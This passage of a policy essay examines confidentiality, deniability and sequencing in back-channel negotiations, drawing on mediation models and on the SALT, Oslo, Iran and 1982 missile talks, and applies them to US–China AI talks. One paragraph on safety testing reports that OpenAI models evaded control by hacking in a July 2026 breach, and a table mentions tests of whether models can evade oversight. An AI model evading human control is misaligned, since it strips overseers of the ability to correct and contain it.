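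Mediators also have a confidentiality rule for caucuses, their private meetings with one side. In the strict version, the mediator repeats nothing to the other side without permission, and usually ends the caucus by asking what to pass on. In a looser version, the mediator may use anything the side has not marked as private. The strict version is safer between governments, because tired negotiators forget to mark what is private.

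### How holding back can prevent a war

Economists have a precise account of why the caucus rule might work. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two rivals who dispute a prize, such as a territory. Each is either strong or weak, and knows its own strength but not the other's. War destroys part of the prize. The mediator is impartial and has no money, army or information of its own, and either side can reject a proposal and fight.

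*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tests the model with a prize worth 100, which war shrinks to 70. Two equally matched sides would each expect 35 from fighting, while a strong side fighting a weak one would take all 70. Each side has an even chance of being strong, so a strong side that doesn't know whether its opponent is strong expects 52.5 from war, the average of 70 and 35, and will refuse an even split of the 100.

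Now each side tells the mediator in private whether it is strong or weak. The mediator follows a rule that both sides know in advance:

- If both say they are weak, propose an even split.
- If one says strong and the other weak, propose 70 to 30 five times out of eight, and an even split the other three times.
- If both say they are strong, propose an even split half the time. Otherwise walk out, which means war.

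Suppose a strong side is offered 50 and cannot tell from the offer whether its opponent is strong or weak. Under this rule the odds are four to three that the opponent is strong, which makes fighting worth exactly 50, so the strong side loses nothing by accepting. If the mediator had revealed that the opponent was weak, the strong side would have fought, because fighting would have been worth 70.

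A weak side has no reason to bluff, because bluffing and honesty both bring it 43.75 on average. Against a weak opponent, a bluff brings an average of 62.5 instead of 50, but against a strong one, it ends half the time in a war that the weak side loses outright. The mediator's readiness to walk out removes the incentive to bluff.

With the mediator, peace follows in 87.5 per cent of cases. If the two sides instead told each other their strength directly, a strong side would always insist on 70 from a weak one, which would make bluffing more tempting. To deter it, the talks would have to collapse more often, in four out of five cases where both sides claim strength. By Hörner and colleagues' formulas, the chance of peace would then be 80 per cent. Even an arbitrator who could enforce a ruling would do no better than the mediator.

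A mediator does better than direct talks only under fairly narrow conditions. In this example, direct talks would do just as well if each side had only a one-in-three chance of being strong. The secret also has to be about who would win. Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for a mediator when each side's secret was how much a war would cost it. Finally, the mediator has to be able to commit to walking out. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator who always presses for a deal may do no better than direct talks. In Kydd's model nobody believes a mediator who cares only about peace, and in Hörner and colleagues' model nobody has a reason to be honest with one. Institutes that depend on holding further meetings would find it hard to walk out.

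In a laboratory experiment, Casella and colleagues had 144 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, play the game for money, sometimes by messaging each other and sometimes through a computer that followed the mediator's rule. When half the players were strong, weak players admitted their weakness 31 per cent of the time in direct messages and 57 per cent of the time to the computer. Yet peace was no more frequent with the computer. A strong player who gets an offer of 50 is only just willing to accept it, and once some weak players bluff, rejecting it becomes the better choice. The participants were strangers who changed partners every round, so a professional mediator with months to spend might do better, though I would not count on it. It is safer to conclude that people are more candid in private, but that a mediator still needs some other way to turn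 their candour into an agreement.

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) added the decision to arm, which brings the model closer to an AI race. Direct talks make any given dispute less likely to end in war. That makes arming less risky, so the sides arm more, and there are more wars overall. In the model, a mediator who withholds information in the way described above avoids this. An AI dialogue that only made racing feel safer could have the same perverse effect.

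### Kissinger and Dobrynin

The model is about keeping a secret from the opponent, whereas in the back channel for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the Americans kept the secret from their own side.

Formal talks between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki in November 1969. A year later they were stuck, because Moscow wanted a treaty only on missile defences, while Washington also wanted to limit offensive missiles. On 9 January 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, went to the Soviet embassy and told Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin that the United States would accept a treaty on defences if the Soviets started no new land-based missiles while talks on offensive weapons continued. The secretaries of state and defence and the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, did not know this channel existed, according to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and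 Arms Control*, which draws on the White House tapes.

The channel did break the deadlock. Soviet leaders agreed in principle by 10 February and accepted the basic terms in late April, and the two governments announced the breakthrough on 20 May. Positions in the formal talks had been leaking to the press, and Kissinger could also bargain over Berlin and a summit in ways that a team of arms negotiators could not. Nixon feared that officials who wanted a quick treaty on defences would give away his main bargaining chip, but Smith does not seem to have been one of them. Arms Control Wonk's blog profile *Gerard C. Smith* says he consistently favoured a combined package, as Kissinger did. Nixon also kept the channel secret because he wanted the credit for himself, which did not help the negotiation.

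Over dinner on 4 May, and then for five hours on a boat that Sunday, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, described to Smith what sounded like a new Soviet proposal but was essentially Kissinger's own offer. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode reproduces Kissinger's telephone call to Dobrynin on 11 May, in which he complained that "Smith never heard of it". Washington now had to answer its own proposal as if it were a Soviet one, and Kissinger could not explain this to his colleagues because "no one knows I have talked with you". He warned of "total confusion". Dobrynin insisted that Semenov's team knew nothing of the channel. According to Arms Control Wonk, Moscow had told Semenov, who then tried to get a better deal from Smith. If so, the American delegation was the only one that did not know about the channel.

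There were also errors of substance. Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, recalls helping to design his own instructions, and says that Nixon was not interested in the technical details of SALT. The people best able to check those details did not know about the offer. The January offer had left missiles on submarines for later, and they were still in dispute on 21 May 1972, five days before the two leaders signed. That day, Kissinger's *Backchannel Message* (1972) told Smith that the Soviet figure of 48 modern submarines was too high a starting point and that it should be 41 to 43. In another message Smith sent the best submarine terms he could suggest "in view of short time". The State Department's editors say that the messages between the two men often show "a dialogue of miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding". The Soviets were building submarines fast and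 might not have given way to anyone, but a briefed delegation would have had more than a year to work on the problem.

The same mistake could happen in an AI back channel if a few political advisers agreed on a limit on training runs without asking engineers whether anyone could measure it.

### Oman, 2012–13

The United States kept its talks with Iran secret from its allies. The United States and five other powers, including Britain, France and Germany, were already negotiating with Iran in public over its nuclear programme, without progress. Oman's ruler, Sultan Qaboos, who had helped to free American hikers from an Iranian prison, offered a private channel. American officials met Iranians in Muscat in July 2012, and William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a larger team there in March 2013. The Americans indicated that they might accept some uranium enrichment in Iran under strict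 limits, the concession that mattered most to Iran. After Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency that June, the meetings became frequent and produced much of the text of the interim agreement that all six powers signed with Iran that November.

Secrecy helped both governments. Neither had to defend the contact at home before it knew whether the other was serious, and critics in Congress, Israel and Tehran had less time to organise. It also meant fewer people had to agree on each sentence.

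But Washington told its partners and Israel only around the end of September 2013, more than a year after the first meeting. When the six powers met Iran in Geneva in early November, the French found themselves looking at a text that they had not helped to write. Their foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, said publicly that France would not accept a fool's game, and the round ended without a deal. The powers tightened the terms, notably on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, and signed about two weeks later. So the delay was short, and the agreement was arguably better for it. The damage to trust probably lasted longer, especially in Israel, whose prime minister called the deal a historic mistake. (He would have opposed it anyway.)

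Secrecy also led to a false public denial. In February 2013, a reporter asked the State Department's spokeswoman whether direct secret talks with Iran had taken place. She said there had been none between the governments, although the meeting in Muscat had taken place seven months earlier. Declining to comment would have been better, because an official who has falsely denied one set of talks is harder to believe about the next.

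### Iran again, in 2025

When Washington and Tehran returned to Oman in April 2025, they hid much less, keeping only the content of the talks confidential. Trump had announced the talks himself, and the dates, cities and heads of delegation were public. At the first meeting, the two teams sat in separate rooms while Oman's foreign minister carried messages between them.

The talks did not stay confidential for long, partly because the negotiators spoke publicly. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested on television that Iran could keep enriching uranium to a low level, then said the next day that it would have to stop entirely. In early June, Axios published the outline of a written American offer that would have allowed Iran limited enrichment for a time. Trump declared the same day that he would allow no enrichment. Iran's negotiators then had to guess whether the written offer or Trump's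 statement represented American policy. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the sixth round of talks was due.

Although the leaks did not cause that attack, they made it harder for either side to float a compromise, because each partial concession became a headline that a leader felt obliged to contradict. When talks are publicly known but their content is confidential, leaders need more discipline than they do in secret talks, because reporters know whom to ask and when.

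### What AI experts should not say in any room

Confidentiality rules limit what outsiders hear, but not what participants learn from one another, and in AI talks some participants may work for a rival. Guest and Williams (2024) name two dangers in *Topics for track IIs*, another IAPS paper. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build systems with offensive or dual-use abilities. The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, which means revealing how capable a country's systems are when its government would rather not. A participant who mentions that an unreleased model has become good at finding software flaws gives the other side's military planners useful information, even without explaining how to build the model.

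Their test is whether people can discuss a subject without non-public technical details or capability information. They found many subjects that pass, though discussing most of them can still reveal some non-public information.

| Theme | Fairly safe to discuss | Where it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming (hiring people to attack a model) | News that a company has begun testing for one particular danger suggests that its model is close to it |
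| National rules | Whether one regulator or several works better | Which risks regulators should treat as urgent |
| International rules | New institutions, and "red lines" that nobody should cross | Evidence from unreleased models |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third parties | Norms on what researchers publish, or a body like the nuclear inspectorate | How a company guards its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model can do |
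| How disasters might happen | Published research on accidents and misuse | Dwelling on cyberattacks, which suggests that the speaker has seen something |
| Technical safety | Safe interaction between AI systems, spotting abnormal behaviour, and stopping systems from seeking power | Methods that also make a model more useful, or that depend on the details of one system |
| Safety tests | How much access auditors need, and how to test whether a model can evade oversight | How to test for weapons skills, since testers often coax the skill out of the model first |

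As the right-hand column shows, people disclose things by what they choose to emphasise. If someone in the meeting mentions that a company has suddenly tightened its security, they reveal that the company thinks its models have become more dangerous. Guest and Williams also point out that the other side may draw the wrong conclusion from such hints, which could be worse than an accurate leak.

Their advice on safety tests needs updating. They thought it safer to share methods for testing whether a model can evade human control than methods for testing whether it can attack, because a rival could hardly turn evasion into a weapon. In the July 2026 breach, however, OpenAI's models evaded control by hacking. The two skills were largely the same, so a technique for bringing out one would probably bring out the other.

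Guest and colleagues recommend that organisers set a clear rule against sharing technical specifics, vet participants carefully, and limit agendas to concepts. Organisers might even leave out researchers who work on the most advanced models. Guest and colleagues also think the danger is easy to exaggerate, because a researcher who wants to spread an insight can publish it. That is reasonable for ordinary research, but less so for what companies deliberately keep secret. Competition law also restricts what rival companies may tell each other, even if the host promises confidentiality.

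Governments will face the same question with the incident alerts that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September. An alert that a model has broken into a foreign network is useful only if it describes what happened, and any description reveals something about what the model can do. It is probably best to tell the other government which systems are affected, when the intrusion began and whether it has stopped, and to disclose the technical flaw only to whoever has to repair it. The Chatham House Rule would not help, because it lets everyone use the information.

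### Companies, legislatures and voters

Some AI developers, such as Alphabet and Meta, are publicly traded, and news that one of them might slow its research could move its share price. American law does not require a company to announce every negotiation. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a manufacturer that had publicly denied merger talks while holding them. The court held that such talks can matter to investors, depending on the likelihood and size of the deal, and that a company may not mislead people about them. The company may still say "no comment". Once it signs a major binding contract outside its ordinary business, however, a listed company generally has to report it within four working days.

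An executive can attend confidential talks but cannot deny that they are happening or promise that a binding deal will stay secret. Participants who learn that a competitor plans to pause a training run also have to avoid trading on that information, and the host should get them to agree to this in writing.

Legislatures have stronger claims. Since 1972 American presidents have had to send Congress the text of international agreements, though they can send sensitive ones to the relevant committees in confidence. The law gives legislators the result but requires little disclosure of the bargaining. Seeing only the result may not win their support. Congress approved the SALT limits on offensive weapons in 1972, but after learning that they allowed the Soviets more submarines than the United States, it asked that no future treaty leave America with lower levels. In 2015 it demanded to review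 the final nuclear agreement with Iran. The agreement never became a treaty, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

The larger objection to confidentiality is that a few officials and executives should not settle the rules in private if advanced AI could harm millions of people. Guest and colleagues accept that confidentiality can reduce accountability in harmful ways, and think it may do more harm than good in talks between governments. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up safety guidelines for genetic engineering. Its main organiser, Paul Berg, believed that letting journalists in had kept the guidelines from looking like the work of a secret club.

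The usual reply is that a process can be public while its content is private. Woodrow Wilson called in 1918 for open agreements "openly arrived at", but soon explained that he objected only to secret agreements, not to private discussion. Under this approach, the public would know that talks exist, who sponsors them and what they are about, and would see any agreement before it took effect. Negotiators could meanwhile explore concessions without having to defend each one in public right away. Argentina did roughly this with the Beagle Channel treaty, which its voters approved.

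Colombia is the harder case for confidentiality. Its government and the FARC rebels met secretly in 2012, then announced formal talks in Havana and held them behind closed doors, though they published drafts along the way. In October 2016 voters rejected the agreement by less than half a percentage point, and the government had to renegotiate it and take the new version to Congress instead of back to voters. Voters could read the terms and were entitled to refuse them, but they had not seen the negotiators make the four years of trade-offs that produced them.

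Publishing the terms of an AI agreement works well for limits on training or rules about weapons, which the public can read and debate. It works less well for the details that make those limits believable, such as where inspectors may look and what they can detect, because publishing them would help cheats. Legislators could see these details in confidence, with independent engineers to advise them. The engineers should also see them before anyone signs, a safeguard Gerard Smith did not have.

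## Deniability and offers that can be disowned

Deniability lets a government or company credibly say that an offer was never its own, which limits the damage once somebody has heard about it. Confidentiality limits who hears about the offer in the first place. Negotiators usually want both, but they can have one without the other.

### Deniable, secret or merely vague

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua is public, yet neither the American nor the Chinese government has to answer for anything the participants propose. A secret promise, however, can be binding. In October 1993, a month after Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) signed their first agreement, Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, wrote to his Norwegian counterpart, Johan Jørgen Holst, and committed Israel to letting Palestinian institutions in Jerusalem stay open. According to Waage (2005), in *Norway's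 Role in the Middle East Peace Talks*, the letter was to remain secret. The PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, revealed it in a speech in Johannesburg the following May, to huge embarrassment in Israel, and Peres could hardly disown a letter he had written himself.

Vague wording also leaves a government room to retreat. The government admits that the words are its own but can dispute what they mean, whereas with a disowned offer the words may be clear and the dispute is about whose they were. During the 1993 talks Arafat wanted a road between Gaza and the West Bank outside Israeli jurisdiction. Holst suggested "safe passage" instead, a phrase that in Waage's view promised nothing. Both sides could sign it and argue later about what it meant.

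The credibility of a denial depends mostly on who spoke. A government can easily disown a professor, but it can disown its chief negotiator only by saying he exceeded his instructions, which is embarrassing even when true.

Negotiators use deniability to explore a concession without being held to it. They can ask, "If we gave this up, what would you do?" and withdraw the idea if the answer is disappointing. They also use it to hide a refusal. When one side makes an official offer and the other turns it down, the first looks weak, the second looks hostile, and both have a public position to defend. If the offer was unofficial, the second side can let it drop and the first can carry on as if it had never made it. That makes it easier for either side to accept something similar a few years later.

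### The mediator's proposal

Lawyers in commercial disputes often use a procedure that protects each side whether it concedes or refuses. When talks have stalled, the mediator asks the two sides whether they would like a mediator's proposal. If they agree, the mediator writes a complete set of terms and sends the same text to both. The terms should be ones that each side might just accept, even if the mediator doesn't think them fair. Each side has until a set date to answer yes or no in private, without conditions or amendments. If both say yes, the mediator tells them they have a deal. Otherwise the mediator tells them only that there is no deal.

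Suppose a deal would be worth 10 to a government. If it openly says yes and the other side refuses, it would lose 15, because critics at home would call it weak and the other side would treat its concession as the starting point for the next round. If it thinks there is an even chance that the other side will accept, saying yes openly brings an average loss of 2.5, so it does better to stay silent. The other side may reason the same way, and then neither speaks, even though both would have taken the deal.

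In a mediator's proposal, the mediator does not reveal one side's yes if the other refuses. If a government gains 10 when both sides accept and nothing when the other side refuses, and the other side is equally likely to accept or refuse, then saying yes gains the government 5 on average.

This assumes that the yes stays secret. If the other side refuses and someone then leaks the yes, the government loses the 15. A one-in-three chance of a leak cuts the average gain from 5 to 2.5, and a two-thirds chance cuts it to zero. That threshold is lower for more embarrassing concessions. If being seen to say yes meant losing 40 instead of 15, the average gain would reach zero at a one-in-four chance of a leak.

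Governments can use up the margin quickly. Suppose ten officials know the answer and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent, and with an eleventh official it exceeds two thirds.

The procedure has an advantage over an ordinary private offer, which the other side hears and can leak. Here, a side that says no never learns the other side's answer, so it cannot leak it. When there are only two sides, one that says yes and gets no deal can work out that the other refused. When several companies answer the same proposal, a company that says yes cannot tell which of the others refused.

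Deniability depends on the mediator keeping each side's answer secret. A mediator who badly wants an agreement could hint to a reluctant side that the other has already accepted, and the accepting side would lose its protection without knowing it. The mediator also has to mean the proposal as final, because a side that expects a more generous one later has a reason to refuse this one.

### How Oslo became official

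The channel that produced the 1993 Israeli-Palestinian agreement was highly deniable when it began. Official talks had been under way since late 1991, mostly in Washington, but Israel would not accept the PLO as a participant. The Palestinian delegates came from the West Bank and Gaza, and they made no progress without the PLO. Arafat had been suggesting Norway as a go-between since 1979. The PLO saw Norway's friendship with Israel and alliance with the United States as advantages.

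On 20 January 1993, two Israeli academics met three PLO officials in the small Norwegian town of Sarpsborg, at a meeting sponsored by a research institute. On the Israeli side only the deputy foreign minister, Yossi Beilin, knew about the meeting. Peres and the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, learned of it after the first round. The Norwegian hosts, Terje Larsen and his wife Mona Juul, a diplomat, booked the flights and hotels, paid the bills and stayed out of the room. Their ground rules required total secrecy, banned dwelling on past grievances and let either side retract anything it had said.

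| When in 1993 | Who joined | What it signalled |
|---|---|---|
| January | Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, Israeli academics; Ahmed Qurei of the PLO, known as Abu Ala', with two aides | Arafat was serious, while Israel was only curious |
| Early May | Holst, Norway's new foreign minister, who sat in and took part | The host government had staked its reputation, and Israel could hardly go on sending academics |
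| Later in May | Uri Savir, director general of Israel's Foreign Ministry | Israel was negotiating with the PLO, and Peres stood behind the talks |
| By early July | Yoel Singer, a lawyer with 20 years in the Israeli military | Israel expected to be held to the text and wanted a stricter one |
| 18 August | Peres in Stockholm and Arafat in Tunis, with Holst speaking for Peres on the telephone | The people who could decide were deciding |
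| September | Rabin and Arafat, who signed letters recognising each other's side | Neither could disown the agreement any more |

In the first months the PLO risked more than Israel did. If a journalist had found the meetings, Israel could have called them a seminar, but the PLO could not, because its own officials were there on Arafat's orders. Abu Ala' did not know whether Peres and Rabin were aware of the talks. Early in May he told Larsen that the Palestinians would leave unless Israel sent an official, and Savir arrived that month.

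Israel then made full use of its right to retract. In March the academics and the PLO had finished a joint draft that provided for binding international arbitration of disputes, Palestinian self-rule in East Jerusalem, and a temporary international trusteeship for Gaza. Singer's new draft dropped all three. No Israeli official had agreed to the old text, so Israel was not breaking a promise. But when the Palestinians returned from Tunis on 10 July with 26 demands of their own, the Norwegians scolded them for backtracking.

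That episode is part of Waage's argument that the weak host ended up serving the stronger side. She attributes this to Norway's weakness rather than to sympathy for Israel. Norway could not reward or punish Israel, which was free to leave at any time, so Norway kept its role only as long as Israel found it useful. But it could press the PLO with promises of aid and warnings that no better offer would come. After visiting Arafat in July, Holst told Peres that he thought Arafat would accept the weaker wording on the road to Gaza. Under a strict caucus rule, he would have needed Arafat's permission to say that. Waage found no sign that the Norwegians gave the PLO similar hints about where Israel might bend. They also stopped telling the United States about the talks, because Israel threatened to end them otherwise.

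The hosts gave both delegations the same cars, hotel rooms and speaking time. Waage thinks this equality helped hide how unequal the two sides were. She concludes that a powerless facilitator can achieve "no more than the strongest party will allow".

Her evidence for the pressure is good, but she cannot show that the PLO would have done better elsewhere. The only mediator powerful enough to pressure Israel was the United States, which had backed Israel's refusal to discuss settlements and the occupation. Holst also argued the PLO's case on one important point, the inclusion of the West Bank town of Jericho, which Rabin had opposed. He warned Peres that Arafat could not win support for an agreement without Jericho, and the final text included it. The PLO won recognition and a territorial foothold in exchange for accepting an interim timetable that postponed the hardest questions.

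The historical record is poor, partly because of deniability. Waage had full access to the Norwegian Foreign Ministry's files and found no minutes, memos or letters from the channel. She had to rely on interviews and participants' memoirs, several of them by Israelis. Keeping no written records protects negotiators from leaks, but it also means nobody can establish afterwards who promised what.

### A walk in the woods

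In 1982 two official negotiators tried something similar without a mediator. The United States and the Soviet Union had begun talks in Geneva in November 1981 on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which could reach Western Europe from the Soviet Union and vice versa. The Soviets had deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. NATO planned to deploy 572 single-warhead missiles from late 1983 unless the talks succeeded. These would be 464 slow cruise missiles and 108 Pershing IIs, fast ballistic missiles that worried Moscow most. President Reagan offered to cancel the whole deployment if the Soviets scrapped all their intermediate-range missiles, but this "zero option" made no progress.

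One afternoon in mid-July (the 16th according to *Time*, the 17th in other accounts), the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, walked in the hills near Geneva with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky. Nitze had brought four papers. According to the biographical chapter *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, they set out the case for a package deal, his assumptions about what each capital would refuse, possible answers to Soviet concerns and 15 elements of a compromise. The two men sat on a pile of felled trees by the road and went through the papers until Kvitsinsky's driver came back.

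*The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) sets out the terms. Each side could have 75 launchers in Europe. An American launcher carried four cruise missiles and a Soviet one carried three warheads, so the United States would have 300 warheads to the Soviets' 225. In return, the United States would give up the Pershing II. The Soviets could keep no more than 90 SS-20s in Asia.

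Nitze had not cleared any of the papers with the White House or the State Department. He later said that Reagan had authorised him to explore "any possibility of significant movement". Richard Boverie, a White House official, thought Nitze had "strayed way off the reservation".

The plan still nearly won support. In ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), a collection of interviews with former American diplomats, Thomas Graham recalled that the military chiefs liked it at first and that Reagan seemed open to it. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the zero option, had been out of town. When he heard about the plan, he had the defence secretary ask for a second meeting, where the plan failed. Perle told Nitze that his trouble was being "an inveterate problem solver".

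The Americans also had serious reasons to say no. In *Private INF Exchange*, a White House directive signed on 15 September 1982, Reagan refused to let the Soviets keep fast missiles while the Americans kept only slow ones. Peter Swiers, who worked on the issue at the State Department, objected that inspectors could never count mobile missiles reliably, whereas under a total ban a single sighting would prove cheating. He also remembered that Washington had persuaded its allies to back the zero option and did not want to abandon them halfway.

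Reagan told his officials to leave the private channel open and wait for Moscow to respond, and he gave them talking points in case it did. The Americans had decided to refuse the plan but were not going to say so first. Graham remembered that neither negotiator ever raised it again. However, a news report from January 1983, which the CIA filed with clippings headed *2 U.S. Peace-Keepers Injured by Mine in Sinai*, said the Soviets had flatly turned the plan down in September. The report is closer to the event and more specific than Graham's recollection, so it is probably right. If so, the Americans did not have to deliver their own refusal.

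The plan stayed secret for six months, until the story reached *The New York Times* in January 1983. Graham remembered 25 or 30 people at a single State Department meeting on the plan, enough to make a leak close to certain by the arithmetic above.

Deniability partly worked. Washington could truthfully say that Nitze had exceeded his instructions, the formal talks went on, and he kept his job. But Boverie saw at the time that disowning the plan would not make the Soviets forget it. They now knew that the chief American negotiator did not expect to get the zero option. In the spring of 1983 Reagan himself offered an interim agreement that would have left missiles on both sides.

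It is hard to say whether the two governments were wrong to refuse. The treaty that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987 abolished all these missiles, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. That was a better result than Nitze's, but it took five more years, during which the Soviets walked out of the talks, and it depended on a change of leader in Moscow that nobody in 1982 could have counted on.

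### When the other side misuses it

In November 1983, days before the first Pershing IIs were due in West Germany, Kvitsinsky telephoned Nitze late at night and asked to meet the next day. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* describes their conversation in Geneva's Botanic Garden. Kvitsinsky brought a message from his government that Moscow would accept if the United States proposed that each side give up 572 warheads, which would have cancelled the NATO deployment entirely. Nitze agreed to pass this on but said he was certain his government would not turn a Soviet proposal into an American one.

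Washington told Nitze to reject the idea. The next day, according to Time, Soviet ambassadors delivered letters in five allied capitals claiming that Nitze had proposed it. A Soviet document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive contains instructions to tell allied leaders confidentially that Nitze had expressed "some thoughts" about a compromise. According to Time, the ploy could have confused the West German parliament, which was about to vote on the missiles. The parliament approved them on 22 November.

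The trick was plausible because Nitze really had acted on his own the year before. A mediator would have made it much harder, because when a mediator writes the terms and sends the same text to both capitals, neither side can pretend that the other wrote them.

### Why deniability has to end

Critics of such talks argue that an offer a government can disown binds nobody, so a government can use the talks to stall or to probe. These cases provide much evidence for that view. Israeli academics spent four months finding out how flexible the PLO was before Israel committed anyone with authority. They were continually surprised by how much the PLO would concede, while the PLO learned mainly what two academics thought. Bohlen and colleagues report that most analysts thought Moscow had little interest in an agreement between 1981 and 1983 and was waiting for European protesters to stop the NATO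 missiles. Talks that commit nobody make it easy for a government in that position to stall.

The best answer is to decide at the start when deniability will end. Nobody did this at Oslo. Abu Ala' forced the change by threatening to leave, but by then his side had already revealed much of its position. A host could instead get both sides to agree that after the third meeting, or once they have a joint draft, each will send an official of the same rank or close the channel. If one side then sends nobody, the other can take that as a refusal. Savir's arrival in Norway mattered to the PLO because, if the talks had leaked after that, Peres could no longer have called them a seminar.

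Nitze's plan had no such date. Neither government had to answer by any particular time, and very few people in either capital had a stake in it. The Americans could leave the channel open indefinitely without losing anything.

Under a mediator's proposal, the two sides' answers become a commitment as soon as both are yes. The method is also a poor way to find out what the other side would accept. A side that says no learns nothing about the other's answer, and one that says yes out of curiosity may be committed to a deal.

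A fixed date may still end talks that needed a few more weeks, and a government that wants to stall can send an official of the right rank who has no authority to agree to anything. But the date at least limits how long the stalling can last and how much the other side gives away in the meantime.

### How deniable are AI talks?

R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue with Tsinghua, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over the outcomes of such talks. They can adopt the ideas they like and leave the rest. He compared this to UN groups of governmental experts on cybersecurity, one of which he worked with.

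The comparison suggests that "total" is too strong. Governments nominate those experts, and in 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by one group's report. Diplomats have quoted it at one another since. A government that was free to ignore an idea may find that awkward once enough others adopt it.

Edelman was also speaking about outcomes, and a government can disown an outcome more easily than it can disown a speaker. Tsinghua is a state university, and Communist Party committees lead Chinese universities. Suppose a Tsinghua professor says over dinner that Beijing might give notice of very large training runs if Washington eased its chip controls. Beijing can say, perhaps truthfully, that the professor spoke privately, but American officials will tend to assume that somebody approved the remark. They might then treat one scholar's idea as an official offer,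 and suspect bad faith when it is later missing from Beijing's position.

The professor knows this and will probably say only what is already safe, so the Chinese side will explore less than the American side. An American think-tank researcher can say almost anything, so Beijing has less reason to take it seriously. This imbalance is similar to the one at Oslo, but milder. A host could reduce it by privately asking speakers whether an idea is their own, whether officials have seen it, or whether officials asked them to raise it. Some would decline to answer, but the host could still warn the other delegation against reading too much into a remark.

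A company's chief executive has almost no deniability. If the head of an AI company tells a rival that she would delay a model if he delayed his, her company cannot say that she was speaking for herself. It can more easily disown a safety researcher or an outside lawyer, but only because they have no power to delay the model. A mediator's proposal suits executives because they can accept or reject it without making an offer themselves.

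Washington can easily disown American companies. It rejected their calls for a slowdown in 2026, so Beijing has no reason to mistake a company's offer for a government's. Chinese companies probably have less distance from their government, so American negotiators would wonder who was behind an offer from one.

### Recordings, leaks and engineers

Nitze and Kvitsinsky had only four papers to worry about. Participants today carry phones that can record, and ordinary meeting software makes transcripts automatically. A speaker can no longer deny words that were recorded, although a government can still deny that it sent the speaker. Because AI can imitate voices, a government can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, and some people will believe the denial. Somebody could also use AI to fabricate a concession that a participant never made, and the participant would struggle to refute it if nobody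 kept a record of the talks.

Banning devices from the room is sensible but does not deal with fabrication. The mediator could also keep a single written record that both sides check at the end of each day and that stays sealed unless both ask to open it. That would have helped Nitze in November 1983, and Waage twenty years later. But somebody could steal the record, so the mediator needs better security than most mediation organisations have.

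Leaks pose a particular problem for limits on AI training. Engineers ought to check whether anyone could measure a limit before leaders agree to it, but each additional person who knows about a secret concession makes a leak more likely. A mediator's proposal belongs to the mediator and commits nobody, so a government can show it to as many engineers as it likes. Only the leader and perhaps one aide need to know whether the government would accept it.

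Some AI agreements need less care than this. Washington and Beijing publicly agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, and neither would have lost much if the other had refused. But an American president who openly offered to limit training and was refused would be accused of trying to give away the lead, and Chinese leaders would be accused of abandoning the effort to catch up. At a bad political moment, being seen to accept such a limit would hurt either leader far more than the deal would help them, so the chance of a leak would have to be low.

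Such a proposal should also expire quickly, because a limit based on today's computing power may mean little in a year. Two or three months is probably long enough for an answer, and a summit makes a good deadline because leaders do not like to arrive with nothing. In September 1987 the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed that their leaders would sign the missile treaty in December, although the text was far from finished. The negotiators in Geneva worked almost around the clock for two months and were still initialling pages on the plane to Washington.

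## Sequencing people, issues and concessions

A summit deadline sets when leaders have to answer, but someone still has to plan the steps before it. Mediators choose which people meet first, which issue they discuss first and which side makes the first concession. Parties fight over these choices because the order often affects who gets what.

### Who meets first

Talks can start with junior people and work upwards, as they did in Norway in 1993, or they can start with leaders. Starting with junior people, such as academics, carries little risk because their failure embarrasses nobody, but they may spend months on ideas that their leaders would never accept. Leaders can settle things in days, but if they fail, there is nobody more senior to try again. President Jimmy Carter took that risk in September 1978, when he brought Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem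 Begin, to his retreat at Camp David after their foreign ministers had met in July and made almost no progress.

James Sebenius, who teaches negotiation at Harvard, recommends planning the order backwards. The mediator identifies the person whose agreement is hardest to get, works out whom that person listens to and whom those people listen to in turn, and then meets first with the people at the end of the chain. For a warning about an AI incident, the hardest person might be a general who has to believe that an intrusion was an accident. The general would ask the army's cyber specialists, and they would want to hear from engineers who had seen the logs. So the engineers on both sides should meet early, although they are the least senior people involved.

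### Which issue comes first

Many mediators start with easy issues, which gets the delegations used to working together and gives each something to show at home. But a settled issue can no longer be traded for something else.

The alternative is to negotiate the issues as a package. Every concession stays provisional until the last issue is settled, so a side can give way on one point in return for a gain on another.

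Suppose a warning system is worth 4 to the stronger side and 1 to the weaker side. A second deal, which would limit the stronger side's best weapon, is worth 5 to the weaker side and leaves the stronger side worse off by 2. Together, the two deals leave the stronger side better off by 2 and the weaker side by 6. If they settle the warning system first, the stronger side has no reason to agree to the second deal. Expecting this, the weaker side will refuse the warning system if it thinks refusing gives it more than a one-in-six chance of getting both deals. If the warning system were worth 4 to the weaker side as well, that chance would have to be better than four in nine.

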